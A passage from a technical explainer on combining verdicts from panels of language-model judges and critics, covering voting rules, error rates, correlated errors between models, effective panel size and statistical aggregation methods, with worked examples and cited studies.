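panel TNR = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × TNR^*k* × (1 − TNR)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from *v* to *n*

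Here *k* is the number of evaluators who reject the solution, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* evaluators from *n*. The last two columns of the table apply the results to 900 sound and 100 flawed solutions.

| Rule | TPR | TNR | Sound but rejected | Flawed but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 0.960 | 0.250 | 36 | 75 |
| Unanimity (one rejection is enough) | 0.815 | 0.763 | 166 | 24 |
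| Veto by two | 0.985 | 0.367 | 13 | 63 |
| Majority vote | 0.999 | 0.104 | 1 | 90 |
| Accept if any evaluator accepts | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0 | 100 |

Majority vote catches fewer flawed solutions than a single evaluator, because three of the five have to object and each objects to a flawed solution only a quarter of the time. Under unanimity, all five have to accept a solution, and a flawed one passes 24 percent of the time (0.75⁵). But false alarms also become more likely, so only 82 percent of sound solutions pass (0.96⁵).

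Requiring evaluators to agree reduces bias only if the rule counteracts their bias. These evaluators accept too easily, so the rule has to make acceptance harder.

Another way to see this is to work out how much each verdict reveals. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by TPR ÷ (1 − TNR), which is 1.28. A rejection multiplies them by (1 − TPR) ÷ TNR, which is 0.16. It takes more than seven acceptances to cancel one rejection, but majority vote gives them equal weight. With nine sound solutions for every flawed one, the probability of soundness depends on the votes as follows:

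| Evaluators who reject | Probability that the solution is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 6% |

The best rule then depends on how harmful each of the two errors is. If accepting a flawed solution is as harmful as rejecting a sound one, the panel should accept any solution with a probability of being sound above 50 percent, which means rejecting a solution only when at least two evaluators reject it. If accepting a flawed solution is five times as harmful, the threshold is 83 percent, and the panel should accept a solution only when every evaluator accepts it.

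A three-way rule could accept solutions with no rejections, reject those with three or more, and refer those with one or two to an expert. Of the 1,000 solutions, the panel would accept 758, reject 11 and refer about 232. If the expert made no mistakes, the TPR of the whole process would be 0.999 and the TNR would stay at 0.76. The expert would accept nearly all the sound solutions that a unanimity rule would reject, but would never see the 24 flawed ones that all five evaluators accepted.

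### Unanimity on database code

*Vibe Coding on Trial* measured this trade-off with real models. The researchers tested 15 open models on writing database queries and used the six most accurate to judge 492 queries. They counted a query as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten databases.

Some single judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60 percent of the wrong ones. When all four or five judges on a panel had to agree, they accepted far fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. The researchers preferred unanimity because a wrong query can corrupt an analysis without anyone noticing, while a rejected query only takes up a person's time.

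Which models were on the panel mattered as well as how many. Panels containing the weaker models tended to be worst at telling correct queries from incorrect ones, and the best panel depended on which model wrote the queries. The study did not test majority vote, so its results don't show how much better unanimity was.

### Finding the direction of the bias

Majority vote among independent evaluators raises a TPR or TNR that is above 0.5 towards 1 and lowers one that is below 0.5 towards 0.

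*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found this pattern when gpt-oss-120b judged each rubric item nine times. For the 80.2 percent of items that the model usually judged correctly, a majority of seven votes was right 99.6 percent of the time. For the other items, accuracy fell from 10.5 percent with one vote to 2.4 percent with seven. The researchers sorted the items using the same nine runs, which exaggerates the contrast, but the effect follows from the formula.

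Not every evaluator is lenient. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting had a TPR of 0.789 and a TNR of 0.733 on mathematical proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was harsh, flagging nearly every physics solution in Yeadon and colleagues' study. The next table applies three rules to panels of five independent evaluators. Each entry gives the TPR, then the TNR. The harsh evaluator has the lenient one's TPR and TNR swapped.

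| Evaluator | Alone | Majority vote | Unanimity | Accept if any accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.96, 0.25 | 1.00, 0.10 | 0.82, 0.76 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| With GPT-5.5's rates on proofs | 0.79, 0.73 | 0.93, 0.88 | 0.31, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.21 |
| Harsh | 0.25, 0.96 | 0.10, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.82 |

Unanimity is a good choice for the lenient evaluators, but with GPT-5.5's rates it would reject more than two-thirds of sound proofs. Majority vote would improve both GPT-5.5's true positive rate and its true negative rate. A developer therefore has to measure the evaluators' rates on the task before choosing a rule.

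The rule in the last column suits work where missing an item is a serious error. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes an earlier project that used several models to select papers for a literature review and kept a paper if any model would include it. The project found more of the relevant papers but also kept more irrelevant ones.

Majority vote can also offset opposing biases. The three judges in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) graded the same material, and Claude passed 63.5 percent of it, GPT-5.4 53.6 percent and Gemini 41.7 percent. A majority vote gives a more stable result because it keeps the strictest or most lenient judge from deciding alone, but a pass rate in the middle isn't necessarily the right one.

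When the judges share a bias, voting can make it worse. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), three judges decided whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They had no option for conflicting evidence. When the evidence did conflict, a single judge chose "supported" or "refuted" in 84.0 percent of cases, and the majority did so in 88.7 percent. A second dataset showed no such increase. Adding a "conflicting" option cut the panel's rate to 18.7 percent, so the missing option had caused most of these verdicts.

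### The 2024 panel study

Panels became popular partly because of Verga and colleagues, who compared a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The judges checked answers to factual questions against a reference answer, so they didn't have to assess any reasoning. The panel decided by majority vote on these questions and averaged the judges' scores for chatbot replies. The table shows how well each judge agreed with people on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa.

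| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4, but so did its best member. Compared with that member, the panel gained at most 0.014 and lost slightly on HotpotQA. GPT-4 scored low on Natural Questions partly because of its prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected it was using outside knowledge instead of just comparing each answer with the reference. When they told it not to "overthink", its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

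The panel still had a practical advantage, because a developer may not know in advance which member will be best. Its scores were also less biased towards particular models. On HotpotQA, the gap between its scores and human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

Jain and colleagues used the same verdicts to test several rules for estimating what share of each model's feedback on students' programs was valid. Each of the 14 models wrote feedback and judged the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. The table gives the error in the estimated share, in percentage points. For the single judge and the voting rules, it is the largest error across those six models.

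| Method | Original data | After repairing missing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 | – |
| Majority vote | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| Veto by four of the 14 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Regression with no human labels | 15.8 | – |
| Regression with five labelled models | 1.2 | Almost unchanged |

Comparing the two errors that Jain and colleagues highlight, 14.8 points for majority vote and 2.8 for the veto, is misleading because only the second comes from repaired data. In the original data, 9.7 percent of the verdicts were missing, often because a judge had misquoted the feedback or used the wrong format. Majority vote needed eight votes of "valid", so each missing verdict counted as a rejection. Looser text matching reduced the missing share to 3.5 percent, and majority vote's error fell to 4.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the veto on the same data.

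The veto also needs human labels, since Jain and colleagues used them to find that four was the best number of votes.

Even the veto missed most invalid feedback. It caught 30.9 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for majority vote, and accepted 95.5 percent of valid feedback. Its estimates of the share of valid feedback were accurate because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled. With 7.5 percent of the feedback invalid, the veto would wrongly reject 4.2 percent of all items and wrongly accept 5.2 percent, so the estimate would be off by 1 point. If half of the feedback were invalid, the same error rates would give an estimate of 82 percent valid instead of 50.

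The panel also behaved more like a few independent judges than like 14. Independent judges with a TNR of 0.25 would have caught 48 percent of invalid feedback with this veto and only 4 percent by majority vote. Because the judges shared errors, both actual rates were closer to a single judge's. According to the paper's text, all 14 judges missed the same 26 percent of the invalid feedback, which no voting rule can catch. Requiring unanimous approval would have caught at most the other 74 percent and accepted only about 58 percent of the valid feedback.

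The regression estimates the judges' error rates instead of counting their votes. It applies the equation behind the single-critic correction formula to every judge-model pair. With 14 models both writing and judging, there are 196 acceptance rates and 42 unknowns: 14 valid shares, 14 TPRs and 14 TNRs. The regression fits the unknowns to the acceptance rates, with a penalty for departing from the human-labelled values. Jain and colleagues got the best results by weighting TNR errors ten times as heavily as TPR errors.

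The human labels are essential because acceptance rates alone can't distinguish good feedback from lenient judges. A 94 percent acceptance rate could mean that 94 percent of the feedback is valid and the judge is perfect, or that 90 percent is valid and the judge accepts 96 percent of valid feedback but rejects only 25 percent of invalid feedback. Without labels, the regression's estimates tended toward the more favorable explanation. With labels from one model, it matched the best voting rule, and with more it did better.

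Lenient judges also make models look more alike than they are. The experts found that 86.5 percent of GPT-4's feedback and 95.4 percent of Claude 3 Opus's was valid. A judge with the same lenient error rates would accept 93.2 percent and 95.0 percent, shrinking the gap from almost 9 points to less than 2. A regression that uses the judge's error rates can restore the gap, but a vote among similar judges can't.

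The 1.2-point figure is an average over the six ways of leaving out one labelled model, so it can't be compared directly with the largest error across six models. But with at least four labelled models, even the regression's worst result was better than the best voting rule's.

The regression takes more work than voting. Labelling the feedback from five of the models took people about 200 hours. Every judge also has to evaluate every model, and the method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same across models. It estimates only the overall share of valid feedback, so deciding whether to accept or reject a particular item still requires a voting rule or a human reviewer.

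### Repeated checks by one model

A developer can also build a panel by running one critic several times. This helps when the critic detects an error on some runs and misses it on others.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared two ways of combining repeated checks of competition proofs. Majority vote barely improved on a single check, whereas rejecting a proof if any check reported an error worked steadily better as they added checks. If a critic finds a particular error only one time in four, a majority vote will usually miss it, but eight runs have a 90 percent chance of catching it at least once.

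The best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. On 1,000 graded proofs, using at most seven checks per proof raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 0.66 to 0.82, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 0.92 to 0.85.

Some of that fall came from mistakes in the labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that the official graders had accepted and the critics had rejected:

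| Critic | Cases reviewed | Real critical error | Minor error | Unfounded complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

A veto therefore does much less harm with the stronger models than with Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose complaints were nearly all unfounded. However, the review focused on cases where a correction would help the critic, so it doesn't measure how often a critic got credit for rejecting a sound proof that the graders had wrongly marked as flawed.

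Running the same model repeatedly can't catch an error that it always misses. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) ran three standard checking methods three times each on 21 research-level proofs. All three methods repeatedly accepted some of the same invalid proofs.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's labels and its 64 checks

To label new proofs for training its critic, DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a veto but also checks whether each objection is justified. Shao and colleagues describe these steps:

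1. The critic writes *n* independent analyses of a proof, each with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the model makes *m* further checks of whether the fault is real and supports the score. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these checks confirm it.
3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
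4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose *n* = 8 and *k* = 2. Six analyses give a proof a score of 1, and two give it a 0. If further checks confirm both objections, the label is 0, even though most analyses accepted the proof. If they confirm neither, the label is 1. If they confirm only one, the proof is either sent to an expert or discarded.

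Majority vote is safer here because confirming an error is easier than finding one. Most analyses may miss an error in a long proof, but once one analysis has pointed to the line, most of the further checks may recognise that it is wrong. Running more analyses also makes the error more likely to be found. If each has an independent 25 percent chance of finding it, at least two will do so 63 percent of the time with eight analyses and 94 percent of the time with 16. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

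For the hardest problems, the system uses unanimity to decide when to stop. It starts with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses in the first round. It keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring ones that report faults. The model then writes a revised proof for each proof-analysis pair. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds.

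Passing 64 checks is a strict requirement. If a critic wrongly rejected a sound proof 1 percent of the time, independently on each check, only 53 percent of sound proofs would pass. But the same model writes and checks the proofs, so all 64 checks could miss an error caused by a misconception.

Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and judged that the system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, it fully solved 11 of 12 problems and made minor errors on the last. According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and the model usually identified the real faults in its other proofs.

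This is good evidence that repeated checking works on competition proofs, but the sample is small. Even if all 20 proofs that passed were correct, the error rate could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Referring uncertain cases to people

A system can decide which cases to refer to people by looking for disagreement between evaluators, as in the five-evaluator example, or by using one evaluator's confidence. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) draws this distinction when discussing *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), which uses confidence and proves a guarantee about the verdicts the system keeps.

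Jung and colleagues had a judge model predict which of two summaries or chatbot replies people prefer. To measure its confidence, they prompted the judge up to five times, each time with a few examples of human preferences, and averaged the probabilities it gave. Confidence is low when the prompts lead to different choices. On one set of chatbot replies, averaging roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error compared with using the probability from a single prompt.

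The procedure then uses a set of human-labelled pairs, usually 500, to choose the confidence threshold. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the judge's accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops when the bound exceeds the chosen limit.

Suppose the limit on the disagreement rate is 10 percent. At one threshold, the judge accepts 200 pairs and disagrees with people on 12, or 6 percent. The 90 percent upper confidence bound is about 8.8 percent, so the procedure continues. At the next threshold, the judge accepts 250 pairs and disagrees on 20, or 8 percent. The bound is now about 10.7 percent, which exceeds the limit, so the procedure returns to the previous threshold.

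The resulting guarantee is that, with 90 percent probability over the choice of calibration data, the judge will agree with people on at least 90 percent of the verdicts it keeps. To reduce cost, Jung and colleagues tried Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, and left a pair undecided if none was confident enough. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each dataset.

| Task | Target agreement | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
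|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot replies | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The safety margin matters, since only 47.5 percent of the GPT-4 runs on summaries met the target when the researchers relied on the observed disagreement rate instead of the upper bound.

But at these targets, people would have to judge between a third and almost half of the pairs. Those pairs were also harder for people, who agreed with the majority 81.5 percent of the time on a sample of undecided pairs, compared with 90.2 percent on judged ones.

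The guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs come from the same source as the new ones. It held when the new replies came from different chatbots, but Jung and colleagues did not test calibrating on one kind of task and judging another. The guaranteed error rate is also an average over all the verdicts kept, so a 10 percent rate could combine 2 percent on short arguments with 40 percent on long ones. Finally, the guarantee concerns agreement with human preferences, so a developer who wanted to use the method for soundness would need expert labels for the reasoning. The developer would probably also want to limit the share of accepted solutions that are flawed, rather than the share of all verdicts that are wrong.

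Later methods extend this approach. *SCOPE* (2026) also limits the error rate among the comparisons a judge keeps. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an uncertain judge of factual answers search the web and refer the case to a person only if it is still uncertain.

All of these methods depend on the judge being less confident when it is wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that this can fail where critics are most needed. On prose without a reference answer, every language model judge it tested was confident even though its accuracy was close to chance. If the calibration set came from that kind of prose, Jung and colleagues' procedure would probably find no acceptable threshold and leave nearly every case to people. If the set came from an easier task, the system could accept many wrong verdicts without any warning.

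Signals from a whole panel can also help decide what to refer. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that majority votes were wrong on 19 to 37 percent of items across five benchmarks. Their risk score combines three signals that need no human labels:

- how evenly the panel is split
- how far each judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers predict
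- how much the verdicts should shift after changes such as swapping the order of the answers

The risk score ranks items by risk but doesn't guarantee an error rate. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the majority was wrong on 23.0 percent of all items and 6.2 percent of the half with the lowest risk scores. On chatbot comparisons, it was wrong on 34.3 percent of all items and 19.5 percent of the lower-risk half.

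If every evaluator confidently makes the same error, neither disagreement nor low confidence will reveal it. As Kohli warns, correlated errors make unanimous agreement much less informative than it looks. A developer should therefore also have people check a random sample of the solutions the whole panel accepted. In the five-evaluator example, about 3 percent of those solutions are flawed, so a sample of 50 would contain one or two flawed solutions on average. A much larger number would mean the evaluators share more errors than the developer assumed.

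## Measuring how independent the evaluators are

When five evaluators accept a solution, their agreement is stronger evidence that the solution is sound if they tend to make different mistakes. A developer can check this by running the evaluators on solutions with reference labels and counting how often they are wrong about the same solution.

### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is right, and each voter independently picks the right one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With *p* = 0.68, the majority is right 76 percent of the time with three voters, 87 percent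 with nine and more than 99.9 percent with 101.

The votes have to be independent given the right answer. Two good evaluators will often agree because both are usually right, and that doesn't violate the condition. But if one evaluator's mistake makes the other more likely to be wrong on the same item, the theorem no longer applies.

In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this condition "notoriously violated", because votes have common causes such as shared evidence. They prove a weaker theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. For example, suppose each evaluator is right 80 percent of the time on ordinary solutions but only 20 percent of the time on misleading ones, a tenth of the total. Each evaluator is right 74 percent of the time overall. A majority vote of nine independent evaluators with that accuracy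 would be right 94 percent of the time, but a majority vote of nine who tend to err on the same misleading solutions is right only 88 percent of the time. Adding more evaluators can't raise this to 90 percent, because the majority would still nearly always be wrong about the misleading solutions.

### What averaging removes

An evaluator's error on a solution has three parts:

- a shared part, which is the same for every evaluator, as when they all overlook the same missing case
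- the evaluator's own part, which comes back whenever it reads that solution again
- noise, which changes from one run to the next

Suppose evaluators score solutions from 0 to 10, and the error variance is 1.6 for the shared part, 1.6 for each evaluator's own part and 0.8 for the noise. The table shows what remains after averaging.

| Scores averaged | Shared | Own | Noise | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
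| One run of one evaluator | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Nine runs of one evaluator | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.09 | 3.29 |
| One run of each of nine evaluators | 1.6 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1.87 |

The general formula needs only the error variance *v* of a single evaluator and the correlation *r* between the errors of two evaluators. The variance of a sum of *n* scores consists of *n* variances, each equal to *v*, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

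*v*[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

In the example, *r* is 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4, and the formula gives 4 × (0.4 + 0.6/9) = 1.87, as in the table. As *n* grows, the second term approaches zero and the result approaches *rv*.

A constant bias *b* shared by every evaluator adds *b*² to the mean squared error, whatever the size of the panel. However, a developer can measure this bias on labelled solutions and subtract it. Shared errors that vary from solution to solution are harder to correct, and they may be the larger problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the labels of 32 models with those of 100 people on three language tasks. Constant bias accounted for only 11.3, 4.8 and 0.1 percent of the panel's squared error.

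### The effective number of evaluators

The effective number of evaluators is the number of independent ones whose average would have the same variance. Setting *v* divided by that number equal to the formula above gives

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Evaluators | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
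| 32 | 32 | 4.44 | 2.44 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.56 |

A panel's effective number of evaluators cannot exceed 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.391, that limit is about 2.6, and going from three evaluators to nine adds half an effective evaluator.

The formula gives the variance of an equally weighted average, so it doesn't measure shared bias or how often every evaluator will miss the same flaw. Suppose three evaluators are each wrong half the time, and knowing that one is wrong tells you nothing about either of the others. All three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, with exactly one wrong the rest of the time. Or exactly two could be wrong three quarters of the time, with none wrong the rest of the time, so that all three are never wrong together. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases.

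*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models tested were wrong on the same 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. A developer who relies on unanimous approval should therefore count the flawed solutions that the whole panel accepts, instead of estimating the number from *r*.

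### Nine judges from seven families

In May 2026, Kohli measured the effective number for nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek on three tasks. Two of the tasks, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "a man is asleep on a train" neither implies nor contradicts "the man is going to work". The third, AlphaNLI, asks which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each task and used the majority answer of 100 people as the reference label.

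To predict how well independent judges would do, Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and measured each judge's error rates in each group. Kohli then ran a simulation in which each judge's vote was drawn independently at those rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
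| Panel accuracy, majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Panel's shortfall, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them, or 90.9 percent. Independent judges would have been right on about 99.98 percent of their unanimous verdicts.

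Using models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason before answering also lowered it, from 2.18 to 1.94.

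### How well the two-vote result holds up

These judges answered short questions about sentences. Critics, who have to follow a long argument and find its first error, might share fewer mistakes or more. Kohli's test closest to a critic's job used RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies. The effective number was 1.99, and the panel was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the best judge. This extends the result to another kind of task but doesn't measure how well a panel judges soundness.

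The reference labels may also exaggerate the correlation. When a label is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. Suppose two judges make independent errors on 10 percent of yes-or-no questions, and 5 percent of the reference labels are wrong. Their measured error correlation will be about 0.25, even though the true correlation is zero. The labels here are majority opinions, and on 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, no answer had the support of half the people. Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

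Kohli chose the best single judge after seeing the results, which favours that judge. With 1,000 items, luck could add a point or two to the top score, so the comparison on MNLI is a tie. Luck is unlikely to explain the judge's 6.5-point lead on SNLI. But a developer would have had to know in advance which judge to choose, and the best one was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A fairer test would choose the judge using half the items and compare it with the panel on the other half.

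Judges' errors can also coincide because some items are harder than others. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that people found similarly hard. The average correlation between judges' errors on MNLI fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty as people experience it explains little of the correlation. However, some sentences may be easy for people but hard for every model, and this test can't detect that kind of difficulty. It would weaken the panel just as much, but replacing one model with another might not help.

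Kohli estimated that ten people have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, about twice the models' figure. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the pooled answers rather than using ten individuals who had each answered every question. The labels' errors could therefore be correlated only because some items were more ambiguous than others. The effective numbers imply correlations of 0.08 on MNLI and 0.16 on AlphaNLI, so ambiguity alone could account for about a fifth of the models' correlation on MNLI and half of it on AlphaNLI.

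Li, Yu and Li found a similar result with a larger panel, calculating effective numbers of 1.97 to 2.23 for 32 judges on the same three tasks. The range was 2.3 to 3.75 when they compared the panel's mix of labels with the full range of human answers instead of the majority answer. An effective number is therefore meaningful only if a report also states what counts as an error.

They also found that replacing at most two members of a panel made up of the five or seven most accurate models could raise the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of the variety of the judges' errors by 25 to 56 percent. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy but made many of the same mistakes as the rest of the panel. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Because the researchers chose the replacements and measured the gains on the same items, the gains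 would probably be smaller on new items.

### Repeated runs and mixed families

Yang and colleagues measured how strongly errors correlate between repeated runs of the same model on the difficult comparisons in LLMBar. The correlations were 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. By the formula above, five runs of a Qwen3 model are equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.05 independent judges, and five runs of a MiniMax model to between 1.3 and 1.4. Repetition helped the proof critics in the previous section more because they often flagged an error on one run and missed it on the next.

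The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. This is a poor test of voting because, under Condorcet's theorem, independent voters who are right less than half the time do worse as a group. Yang and colleagues' predictions across all the repeated-run panels are better evidence. When they assumed independence, their predictions of a panel's accuracy on LLMBar had a median error of 7.8 percentage points. Allowing for the measured correlation reduced it to 0.8 points. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than predicted under independence.

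*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched 33 and 13 percent of the time. Some of the excess agreement may come from the questions, since two models that have nothing in common can both choose a tempting wrong option.

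Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Choosing the strongest model from each company may therefore produce a panel that makes fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be common to all its members.

Lower correlation isn't always worth having if it comes with lower accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the probability that two evaluators both accept a false claim:

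*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each evaluator accepts, and *r* is the correlation between their errors on those claims. If each evaluator accepts 20 percent of false claims and *r* is 0.36, the share that both accept is 9.8 percent. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2 percent. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but lowering *p*₁ and *p*₂ to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent.

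In tests of 15 open models, the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without reference labels. They give both evaluators a pair of opposite claims, one true and one false, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both evaluators accept both claims, they share at least one error. Counting these cases gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because two evaluators can both reject the true claim and accept the false one without contradicting themselves.

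Shared errors are less common on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models answer the same questions and found almost no unanimous wrong answers in competition mathematics. The rate was 3.0 percent on graduate-level science questions, where the models shared tendencies such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models are unlikely to agree on one. This advantage doesn't apply to critics that output only "sound" or "flawed", because all critics that misjudge the same argument give the same wrong verdict.

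### Combining votes without assuming independence

The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates evaluators' error rates without reference labels. It starts with a guess at the right labels, estimates each evaluator's error rates from them, and uses those rates to improve the guess. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. The method assumes that evaluators' errors are independent given the right label, so it can underestimate the error rates of two evaluators that tend to make the same mistakes.

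Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add the dependence to the model. An Ising model, which comes from physics, gives each judge a tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a tendency to vote yes together. Both can differ between items whose right answer is yes and items whose right answer is no. If *J*ᵢ is 1 when judge *i* votes yes and 0 otherwise, the log-odds that yes is right are

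*b* + Σ*a*ᵢ*J*ᵢ + Σ*c*ᵢⱼ*J*ᵢ*J*ⱼ

The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote. The second runs over pairs of judges and adjusts for what their agreement reveals.

In a three-judge example on the researchers' conference poster, that adjustment reverses the majority. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Judge A accepts 60 percent of sound solutions and rejects 60 percent of flawed ones. Judges B and C behave as follows:

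| Solution | Both accept | They disagree | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 35% | 60% | 5% |
| Flawed | 45% | 10% | 45% |

Suppose A rejects a solution and the other two judges accept it. This happens for 0.4 × 0.35 = 14 percent of sound solutions and 0.6 × 0.45 = 27 percent of flawed ones. If sound and flawed solutions are equally common, the chance that this one is sound is only 34 percent, even though the majority accepted it. A method that used each judge's error rates but assumed independence would put that chance at 53 percent.

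Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges doesn't always fix the problem. They construct a case where every judge is better than chance, but on some items nearly all of them give the same wrong answer. A vote weighted as if the judges were independent keeps making these mistakes however many judges it includes, while a rule that uses the pattern of agreement makes almost none once the panel is large enough.

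They tested the method with ten judges, including Claude, Llama and DeepSeek models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80.4 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| Toxic comments | 69.5 | 69.4 | 79.2 |
| Accuracy of summaries | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.1 |

The method needs no labels, but it does need many items. These results used between 1,000 and 3,000 to fit the model.

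Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for hidden causes that affect many judges at once, such as a liking for long answers. For graded scores, the method has four steps:

1. It measures how each pair of judges' scores vary together after allowing for the other judges.
2. It separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them.
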